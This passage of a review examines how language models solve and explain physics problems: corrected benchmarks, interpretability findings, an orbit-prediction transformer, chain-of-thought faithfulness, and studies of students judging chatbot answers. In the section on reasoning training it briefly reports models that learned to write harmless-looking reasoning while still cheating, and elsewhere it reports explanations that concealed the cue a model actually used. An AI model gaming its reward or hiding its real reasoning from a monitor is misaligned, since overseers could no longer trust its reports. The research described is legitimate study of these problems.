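| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
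| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

These increases have different causes. On PRISM-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol went from the equivalent of 13 correct answers to about 70, mostly because the new grader recognised answers the old one had rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had the equivalent of about 95 correct answers before the correction (47.3% of 202) and 91 after (78.7% of 116). The percentage rose because Ansari and colleagues removed 86 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and that the reviewers considered defective. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but it does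 not show how the model would do on repaired versions. The reviewers also did not check the questions it had passed, where a wrong answer might have matched a wrong answer key.

The two teams that examined Humanity's Last Exam also found different proportions of defective questions. The 86 defective questions are 43% of the text-only physics questions. While preparing their numbered solutions, Yeadon and colleagues corrected the answer key for 14 of 90 questions and dropped another 11, or 28% in total. They had already filtered out multiple-choice and recall questions, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may come from how strictly each team judged a missing assumption.

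The results on the repaired benchmarks are more convincing. The corrected CMT-Benchmark keeps 49 of the original 50 questions. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on the 56 challenges as originally worded when specialists graded its answers against their own solutions.

Low benchmark scores had been the main evidence that models were weak at advanced physics. The news site The Decoder, for instance, reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1% on CritPt and fell far short of working as an autonomous scientist. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.7% before the benchmark was corrected and 54.6% afterward, so the original scores greatly exaggerated a real weakness. The correction does not affect errors that physicists found by reading transcripts, such as GPT-3.5's circling rocket, because finding them did not depend on an answer key.

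### What strong models still get wrong

GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91% of the retained physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam at least once in four attempts, but its average score across attempts was 79%. The published counts imply that between 25 and 41 of the 116 questions received both accepted and rejected answers. A language model graded the answers, so a few of these mixed results may reflect changes in the grader's verdict. Still, even a strong model gives inconsistent answers across repeats when the questions are hard enough.

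Ansari and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at most once in four attempts. In one of these questions, the model had to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams used in particle physics. It correctly found 48, 16 and 128 in every attempt, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

Another of these questions, about a projectile that explodes in flight, uses first-year mechanics. The forces between the fragments cancel, so their centre of mass continues along the original path while they are all in the air. Once one fragment lands, the ground pushes on it and the rule no longer holds. The fragments in this problem could land at different times, but all four attempts applied the rule to their landing positions. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake with the right-hand rule in 2024.

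### Research problems

Newer models do even better on unpublished research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to gravitation. A typical problem takes a leading expert up to a day and requires adapting a known technique to a new case. With web search and computing tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46. Each model had one attempt per problem, and differences this small do not show which model is better.

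Astra originally scored in the high eighties, according to Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind the benchmark (quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok, 2026). *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the researchers then showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions, and when the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors and corrected them. The only problem Astra ultimately missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depends partly on bending the terms of the question.

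Some of the other models' errors resemble those in the Yale study. One problem requires adapting equations from a published paper about five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took the starting conditions from a related paper instead of from the question.

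Success on such problems does not yet extend to whole research projects. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and did not fully solve any. In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), Sous, one of the leaders of the Yale study, writes that models still "drift, make inconsistent choices, forget previously established work" during a project. Models may find experimental physics harder. A forum post, *ai is bad at physics*, describes a preprint from Peking University in which agents easily answered questions about the methods of experimental papers but did not fully reproduce any of the numerical results, because they made small errors in data analysis and simulation.

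### From solving a problem to explaining it

A model that can solve these problems almost certainly has the physics needed for a first-year course. If it makes a mistake about elementary mechanics, it most likely misread the question or misapplied a law, since it can usually state the law correctly.

Students may not get the performance in the table, however. The researchers set the models to high or maximum reasoning effort and often gave them tools. A student may use a cheaper model or a faster setting, and either can make a large difference, as reasoning effort did for GPT-5.2 on the falling-pendulum item. Gemini 3.8 Flash with web search solved 34 of the 50 research problems, and GLM-5.3 solved 21. The Yale team also excluded questions with pictures, including 549 from PRISM-Physics, and pictures caused most of the recent errors on concept inventories.

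The scores also give little information about the text between the question and the answer. Yeadon's labels cover that text, but they do not penalise a missing derivation, which may be the part a beginner needs. They also do not show whether a model would apply a principle consistently from one problem to the next, which the same three models often failed to do in Zhang's invented worlds.

Chatbots can help check a student's working, but with some of the same limits. Donaldson and colleagues found that recent models mark fully correct handwritten solutions fairly reliably but are slightly too generous with partly correct ones. A student could therefore think a partly wrong solution is better than it is.

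Many beginners' questions call for an explanation, with no separate final answer to mark. For example, a student might ask why a thrown teddy bear is still accelerating at its highest point. In a calculation, a wrong factor can cancel out and leave the final answer correct, but a false sentence in an explanation leaves part of the answer wrong.

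## Why a model's explanations disagree

Physicists who grade a model's explanations see only the question and the reply, so they can show that an explanation is wrong but have to infer why. Other researchers have trained small models on simple physics, or traced parts of the computation inside a chatbot. Their work suggests several causes, and a single bad explanation may have more than one.

### Phrases that usually go together

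A language model learns which words tend to follow others. True and false statements about physics share most of their vocabulary, so a model can produce a familiar phrase where it does not apply. West suspected this was why GPT-3.5 predicted that a rocket would move in a circle, since physics texts often mention perpendicular forces and circular motion together. Training text also mixes experts' accounts with common misconceptions, and learning to predict the next word does not by itself train a model to distinguish them.

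In a published example from May 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic asked GPT-4 why a NASCAR driver had won a race by grinding the car along the outer fence in the last lap. To round a bend of radius r at speed v, a car of mass m needs an inward force of mv²/r. The other cars got this force from tyre friction alone, but the fence also pushed the winner's car inward. If the fence pushed three times as hard as the tyres, the total force would be four times that of the tyres alone, and the car could go twice as fast. GPT-4 replied that scraping the fence is not usually a good strategy, because it damages the car and slows it down. That may be true of most races, but it doesn't explain why scraping the fence worked in this one.

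Polverini and Gregorcic also point out that language models have no experience of the world apart from language. This may explain errors that few people would make, such as describing an object that keeps rising after reaching its highest point.

If misconceptions in the training text were the main cause, models should make the same mistakes as students. Sometimes they do, but on Tufino's inventory they often chose different wrong answers from students. The idea is also hard to test because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training text, so outsiders cannot count how often competing phrases occur in it. Newer models presumably learn from similar text but make far fewer of these errors, so the text cannot be the whole explanation.

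### Continuing from a wrong phrase

A language model picks each token partly at random, then continues from that token. Suppose an explanation has five points where the model has a 12% chance of producing a wrong phrase. If the choices are independent, 47% of explanations will contain at least one wrong phrase (1 − 0.88⁵).

The best evidence that a model then sticks to such a phrase comes from outside physics. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers identified "features", patterns of internal activity that represent recognisable concepts or functions. In one experiment, a trick prompt led the model to begin an answer it should have refused. Even after the model had detected that it should refuse, features that promote grammar and self-consistency kept the answer going, and it refused only after finishing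 the sentence. If a model happens to choose a wrong word in a physics explanation, the same pressure could lead it to add several sentences of false support.

A commenter on the forum post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* suggested that this mechanism causes factual errors in general. The post's author agreed that it was part of the problem, and suspected that a model that compared whole 50-token continuations would avoid most invented claims. Doing so would take too much computation to be practical.

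Several results do not fit the explanation that a model picks a phrase by chance and then defends it. In the teddy-bear answer of 2022, ChatGPT returned to the right acceleration after writing that there was no net force. A model that always defended its last phrase would have changed the acceleration to zero. Chance also cannot explain why GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to the drone item thirty times. A model may also commit to what it will say before it starts writing it. Anthropic found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, had selected the final word, "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

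### Stating a rule and applying it

A model can state Newton's second law by reproducing a sentence found in many textbooks. To apply the law, it has to match each term to something in the question and work out the consequences, for a setup that may not appear in any textbook. This difference would explain why GPT-4o usually stated the right-hand rule correctly and then misapplied it, and why GPT-3.5 predicted that a ball would go west after correctly writing that it would leave along the tangent.

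Polverini and Gregorcic found the same gap in a question without any spatial layout. In eight separate chats, they asked GPT-4 which of two bodies with equal kinetic energy K has more momentum. It correctly chose the heavier one four times. In one of the wrong replies, it correctly derived each body's speed as √(2K/m) and gave momentum as mv. Those formulas are enough to answer the question, but GPT-4 wrote that it could not directly tell which momentum was greater without numbers. It then argued that the lighter body's extra speed more than makes up for its smaller mass. In fact, a body with a quarter of the mass has twice the speed and half the momentum.

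Some of Anthropic's results show that a model can combine facts instead of only reciting a memorized answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas, then combined them with the fact that Austin is its capital. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate fact. But this chain has only two steps, and both facts are well known.

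The idea that stating and applying are separate abilities also does little more than describe the errors. Explaining them requires evidence about what happens inside the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) looks for such evidence in mathematics by comparing a model's internal representation of whether a problem is solvable with its representation of what it will write about the problem's solvability.

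### Losing detail in a picture

A model that accepts images first converts the picture into numbers, typically one list for each small patch. If the conversion loses the exact angle of a line or the point where it ends, the model may rely instead on what is typical of such problems. Gemini 3 Pro may have done this when it assumed that boats are slower than drones.

Replacing a picture with a written description shows how much of a model's difficulty comes from the picture. GPT-4's score on the question about a lift rose from 10% to 100% when it was given a description of the graph. But the comparison does not show whether detail was lost when the picture was converted for the model, or reached the model and was misinterpreted. On the drone item, GPT-5.2 seems to have registered the slant on the page correctly but failed to allow for perspective. It also did better on the frictionless-water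 item with more reasoning effort, which suggests, but does not prove, that the necessary detail had reached it.

To distinguish between the two possibilities, researchers would have to check what information remains after the conversion. In a study of planetary orbits, researchers checked this for coordinates instead of pictures.

### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

A model may also have many rules of thumb, each of which works for some questions, rather than a single account of the physics. For comparison, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predict positions very well. Newton explained the ellipses with a force law that also applies to many other problems.

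Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of planet positions, with every coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

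The researchers investigated what lay behind these predictions by giving the model a little data on a new task and studying how it generalised. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything else. They made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

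The researchers next asked the model to predict the gravitational force itself, which is Gm₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the forces in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies.

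| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law. Those for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not include distance, and their values always lie between about 0.54 and 1, so the force could never vary by as much as a factor of two. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from the smallest orbit to the largest would weaken the force almost 20,000-fold.

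As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples. When they trained a new transformer on systems of two bodies with similar masses, the procedure gave the formula m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

Models trained on the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves. When researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the models often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The models had kept enough information to predict legal moves without having the whole board. If a chatbot similarly has only as much physics as it needs to write a plausible next sentence, its explanations could disagree with one another.

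Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they listed a planet's position at 450 points in time and gave the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses stay the same within a system, so anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could calculate all the other forces from one. In the published example, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 27.0, so it should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at 25.6. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

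### Objections to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The transformer treats each bin as a separate token and starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours. They tried to recover each coordinate from the numbers that represent its token in the published model, and the fit was only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the model's internal representation, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Calculating an inverse-square force requires distances, which the model cannot measure in this representation.

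The researchers then trained transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to teach the models to handle small errors. When a model was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When a model was given only the last two, its internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999).

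The reason is Newton's second law. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt², where r(t) is the present position and a(t) the acceleration. The last two positions give the first two terms, so the model only has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a longer history, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions.

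Transformers can therefore represent Newtonian forces, so Vafa's result does not reveal a fixed limit of the architecture. But Liu and colleagues' best predictor used ellipses, which confirms that accurate prediction does not require a force law. Their test was also easier because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also looked for the force inside the model, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could use it in a new task.

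All five formulas came from the same trained model, and the only difference was which 1,000 of its predictions the researchers sampled. If the predictions do not follow any simple law, a search program may return a different formula for each sample, so the five formulas are weak evidence that the model had five laws.

The transformer was also trained only on coordinates, while a chatbot learns from texts that state and use Newton's laws. Zhang's invented worlds are closer to a chatbot's situation. In those worlds, models from 2026 could often describe how a spring, a cup and a top each decayed without identifying that all three followed the same rule.

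### Explanations that do not describe the computation

A model's answer and its explanation may come from partly separate processes, and then the two can disagree. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that an explanation is faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps, and no important cause is missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include the bad reasoning.

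Two 2023 studies described by Barez and colleagues showed that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, then argued for that answer in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to see whether the answers changed. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, the model still answered 12, so it evidently had another way to reach the answer.

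Anthropic's researchers looked directly at how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but have to learn to do arithmetic without such help. The school method is correct and is the more useful reply for a pupil, but it isn't how the model got the answer.

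Sometimes the model's written steps matched its actual computation. To find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers could see that it was. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number and suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that led there. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation, and in early 2025 a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse.

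Later researchers have tested models trained to reason at length, typically by putting a hint in the prompt and counting how often a model that uses the hint also mentions it. In figures that Barez and colleagues collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another test, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. Reasoning training therefore seems to help, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison favouring reasoning models used only one type of hint and one benchmark.

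Leaving out a hint may also make an explanation incomplete without making it false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling many explanations for the same question. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one small model's rate of faithful explanations rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. Some rise is inevitable if one success is enough, because a model that mentions the hint in 13% of its explanations has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly helped with two other types of hint, which is more telling. A learner usually reads only one explanation, however.

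When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps, the text serves as working memory and the answer depends on it. Many conceptual physics questions need only a short chain of reasoning, so a model may be able to answer them without using the explanation it writes. Hint tests cannot show whether the model used its explanation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead track a model's internal activity as it writes each token, and train a classifier to detect where the text stops being faithful to the model's computation (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*).

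Unfaithfulness does not explain every wrong explanation. GPT-5.2's account of the drone item may have described exactly how it reached its wrong answer.

### What reasoning training changes

Developers train reasoning models partly on problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes out a solution, and training makes reasoning that led to a right answer more likely. This reduces several of the causes of inconsistency. A familiar but misplaced phrase becomes less likely if it tends to produce wrong answers. The model also gets practice in applying laws to particular cases. Because it writes more before it answers, it can go back and correct a wrong phrase it happened to produce. GPT-5.2's results fit this account, since most of its physics errors disappeared at higher reasoning effort.

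However, better answers do not prove that the written reasoning has improved. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped models solve problems they had failed. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Part of the benefit may come from the computation that extra tokens allow.

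Training of this kind does little to correct errors that do not change the answer. Such errors appeared in 22 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers that Yeadon's team found. The training also does not require a language model to use a single physical model, because a set of rules of thumb that covers the training problems would earn the same reward. And if a language model interprets a slanted line in a drawing literally, more reasoning may only produce a more careful derivation of the wrong answer.

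Rewarding good explanations directly is difficult. Barez and colleagues describe work by Tanneru and colleagues, who penalised inconsistencies during training with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not produced the answer. Baker and colleagues based part of the reward on a check of the written reasoning, and their models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating at the task. Rewarding physics explanations for sounding expert could likewise train a model to sound expert without being right.

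### Whether such errors show a lack of understanding

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes the failures of language models to "a lack of cognitive models of the world". Polverini and Gregorcic wrote in 2023 that these models produce text without human-like understanding or reasoning. The inconsistent answers seem to support both views. Someone who understood Newton's third law would not apply it to a truck and a car and then fail to apply it to a woman and a crate.

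The forum post *Against LLM reductionism*, which quotes Marcus, disputes the claim that what happens inside these models is merely shallow. *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* takes a position in between, arguing that a model has usable knowledge of many topics, but in fragments that do not fit together, and that it switches between them as the context changes. For example, a model can calculate the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books, and the author doubts that such a model clearly separates fantasy from reality. A physicist objected in the comments that GPT-3.5's reply had made clear that bludgers are fictional, and that a physicist would happily answer the question in much the same way.

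People also misapply rules they can state, which is a common reply to the sceptics. Students recite Newton's third law and then say that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back. *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* points out that some students choose an equation because it contains the quantities in the question. A misapplied rule therefore does not prove that a person or a model completely lacks understanding. But a teacher whose student kept making such mistakes would conclude that the student had not yet understood the rule, so the comparison with students does not show that models understand physics.

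People also give reasons for their choices that were not the real ones. Barez and colleagues still want to hold models to a higher standard when someone relies on a model's explanations. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and professional licences. Training can separate what a model says from what it thinks, even by accident, and people do not normally undergo such training. Researchers are also free to examine a model's computation in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

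More specific criteria would make the dispute easier to settle. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) proposes three for calling a pattern inside a model a concept: the pattern should carry over to new systems of rules, hold up across subjects and models, and help to cause the model's judgements. The Texas experiment meets the third criterion for one fact about geography. Liu and colleagues found a pattern that corresponds to force, but did not test whether it carries over to new rules. Zhang tested new rules, but only through what the models wrote, and the models passed 12 of 45 trials. However, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in physics, which would be very hard to do with memorised phrases alone. A model can evidently solve such problems and still fail to apply a simple rule everywhere it holds.

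## Whether learners notice wrong explanations

A false sentence in an explanation does little harm if the reader spots it. The people who found the errors described so far knew physics well and often had an answer key. Learners usually have neither advantage, because they ask for explanations of topics they do not yet understand.

Researchers have studied how learners deal with natural errors, which a model makes on its own, and planted errors, which the researchers add to a chatbot's answers so they can compare people who saw the errors with people who did not. The physics studies use natural errors and mostly ask learners to judge an explanation. The best evidence on how errors affect learning comes from statistics, mathematics and computing.

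### Physics students rating ChatGPT's answers in 2023

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) describes a February 2023 study in which about 100 students at the University of Göttingen rated the answers to three mechanics questions, scoring each answer's scientific accuracy and language from 1 to 5. Each question came with four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had written three of them, all of which were wrong, incomplete or misleading. The researchers had written the fourth, which was correct.

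The easiest question was about rolling motion, and most of the students had seen it in an exercise a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct answer 4.0 for accuracy. The published averages imply that they rated ChatGPT's answers about 2.1 for accuracy but 3.6 for language, so they could recognise a well-written answer as wrong.

The hardest question asked why paper scraps at the bottom of a stirred glass of water collect in the middle. In rotating water, the pressure is higher at the edge, which pushes the water inward and keeps it circling. Friction slows the water at the bottom, so there the same push drives it towards the centre, and it carries the scraps along. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed the scraps' final position to "the natural balancing of the currents", which explains nothing. Students rated its language about as highly as that of the correct answer, and its accuracy only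 somewhat lower. (The paper's abstract describes the two as equally rated, but its results show a difference in accuracy, with p = 0.01.)

The students also estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, students who expected to do well rated the correct answer further above ChatGPT's than those who expected to do badly. On the hardest question, which was new to most of them, their expectations made no difference to the ratings. Physics staff who rated the answers in a pilot saw a wider gap in accuracy between the correct answers and ChatGPT's than the students did.

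Answers that scored well for language also tended to score well for accuracy, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues infer that good language made answers seem more accurate. Seeming inaccurate could also have lowered an answer's language score, because half of that score was for comprehensibility, and an explanation that makes no sense is hard to comprehend. The students could also compare each wrong answer with a right one, an advantage that chatbot users normally lack.

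### Accepting or rejecting GPT-5.1's solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1, shown one at a time. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each solution gave an answer choice and a brief reason. Two of the solutions were wrong, with natural errors on questions where the model had chosen the same wrong option in most of 100 runs.

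| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and accepted the right ones 79% of the time. The paper sometimes reverses this result. Its conclusion that students do not reliably detect wrong solutions is stronger than these counts support.

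Students can have a high detection rate partly because they distrust answers in general. A student who rejected everything would have caught both errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. At the rates in the survey, a student would reject about 9 of the wrong answers and 19 of the 90 right ones, so about two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. Students would probably be less suspicious of a chatbot that was usually right, but might then miss more of its errors.

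Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgements were correct. Most reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong, including several who accepted a wrong solution.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.36, p = 0.025). Deutsch and Oca interpret this to mean that frequent users were worse at detecting errors. But in 16 of the 22 mistaken judgements, students rejected a correct solution, so frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Students who were more confident that they could spot AI errors also did slightly worse, although chance could explain that result (p = 0.066). Deutsch and Oca also asked about coursework but report no link between it and accuracy.

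### Solutions that students cannot follow

Students may have good reason not to accept a correct solution. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) asked 20 trainee physics teachers to find the electric field near a charged rod, and then to have a chatbot solve the same problem. Seventeen used GPT-5.4 mini and three used Gemini 3 Flash. All 20 chatbot solutions were correct, but no trainee accepted the chatbot's solution as valid after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and the other four did not accept it.

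Twelve of the 20 had not reached a consistent result themselves, mostly because they could not set up or evaluate the integrals. They had trouble following the same steps in the chatbot's solution. One wrote that they could not accept the integration steps "because I do not know whether they are correct".

A student can test such a result without following the integration. For a rod of length L and charge Q, at a perpendicular distance d from one end, the field component pointing away from the rod is kQ/(d√(d² + L²)), where k is Coulomb's constant. Far from the rod this becomes kQ/d², the field of a point charge. Very close to the rod it becomes kQ/(dL), which is half the field of an infinitely long wire with the same charge per unit length, as expected at the end of a long rod. Many wrong formulas would fail at least one of these tests, though passing both does not prove a formula correct.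 The problem itself asked for these two limits.

The students had written criteria for a valid solution and attempted the problem before they saw the chatbot's solution, which probably made them more careful than usual. None of the chatbot's solutions was wrong, so the study shows that the students were cautious but doesn't test whether they could find errors.

Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026), in *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, used a solution with flaws the model had made on its own. OpenAI's o4-mini had to plot the height of a small ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. It skipped the numerical integration that the plot required and did not clearly define one of the angles it used. Twenty-four groups of three students in a first-semester university course evaluated the solution.

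Fifteen of the groups had prepared by solving a simpler problem about a rolling ball. Many of them accepted o4-mini's solution because it looked polished, and several criticised it because of their own misconceptions. The other nine groups had prepared by answering guided questions about an AI solution to the simpler problem, and they more often found the flaws that experts had found. Borse and colleagues describe these patterns without counting them. All the groups in a lab section prepared the same way, so differences between sections could explain some of the contrast.

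The groups that criticised the solution for wrong reasons show a weakness of accept-or-reject surveys. A student who rejects a wrong solution because of a misconception counts as having detected the error, but has not understood it.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested what happens when people learn from a chatbot that makes mistakes. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in a setting like an online course. For each topic, they planted a specific factual error in the chatbot's answers. A comparison group used a version without errors.

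The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. While working through practice problems, they could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they liked. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Participants still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

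Participants who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not. Undetected errors also lowered participants' belief in their own ability. Participants had the chatbot available while solving the problems, so the scores show that its errors affected their answers but don't measure how long any false belief lasted. The chatbot's errors were directly relevant to the topic, whereas many of the natural errors Yeadon and colleagues found in correct solutions were side claims or slips that did not affect the result.

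The 15% and the 92% in the engineering survey measure different things. The engineering students were asked to judge every solution, and someone guessing would have rejected half of the wrong ones. The statistics learners had to decide, in the middle of other work, that an answer needed checking. They were also still learning the topic, whereas the engineering students had taken, or were taking, a relevant course. A student using a chatbot for homework is closer to the position of the statistics learners.

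Interviews with the participants suggested why they missed so many errors. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, but a beginner may know too little for any conflict to arise. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Scores fell most among women and among people who knew less about statistics. Stevens News does not give the size of these differences, and with 177 participants in total, the subgroups are small. The researchers call the study a quasi-experiment, so other differences between the groups are harder to rule out than in a fully randomised trial.

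The result for prior knowledge fits evidence from programming. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, describes work by Prather and colleagues in which stronger beginners could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, while those already struggling could be led further off course. Dahlkemper's study found a similar pattern in physics on its easier questions. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests introducing chatbots only after students know the basics of a concept.

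### Wrong feedback in mathematics

Wrong explanations do not always reduce learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 mathematics problems to work on. Three groups received feedback from a language model. One group's feedback was accurate, half of another's contained errors, and all of the third's did. The fourth group received no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the lessons.

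As expected, learners with accurate feedback improved more than those with none. So did the learners whose feedback always contained errors. They also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than those with no feedback. Learners who saw more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at identifying wrong feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed something was wrong and so thought harder. That is plausible, but feedback with an error can also contain a correct method or answer, and learners may have benefited from the correct parts. An experiment could test the two explanations by comparing errors in side remarks with errors in the main step.

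The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than the group that got no feedback. Feedback that is sometimes right may be harder to learn from, because the learner has to work out which parts to trust. However, this result does not show that half-wrong feedback is worse than entirely wrong feedback, because one group can miss a significance threshold by chance.

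The results may differ from those of the statistics study because of when people saw the errors. Feedback follows an attempt, so learners can compare it with their own working. The statistics learners could consult the chatbot before they had their own answer. Li's team also measured their accuracy during practice rather than their improvement from one test to another.

### Answer length, expressed uncertainty and warnings

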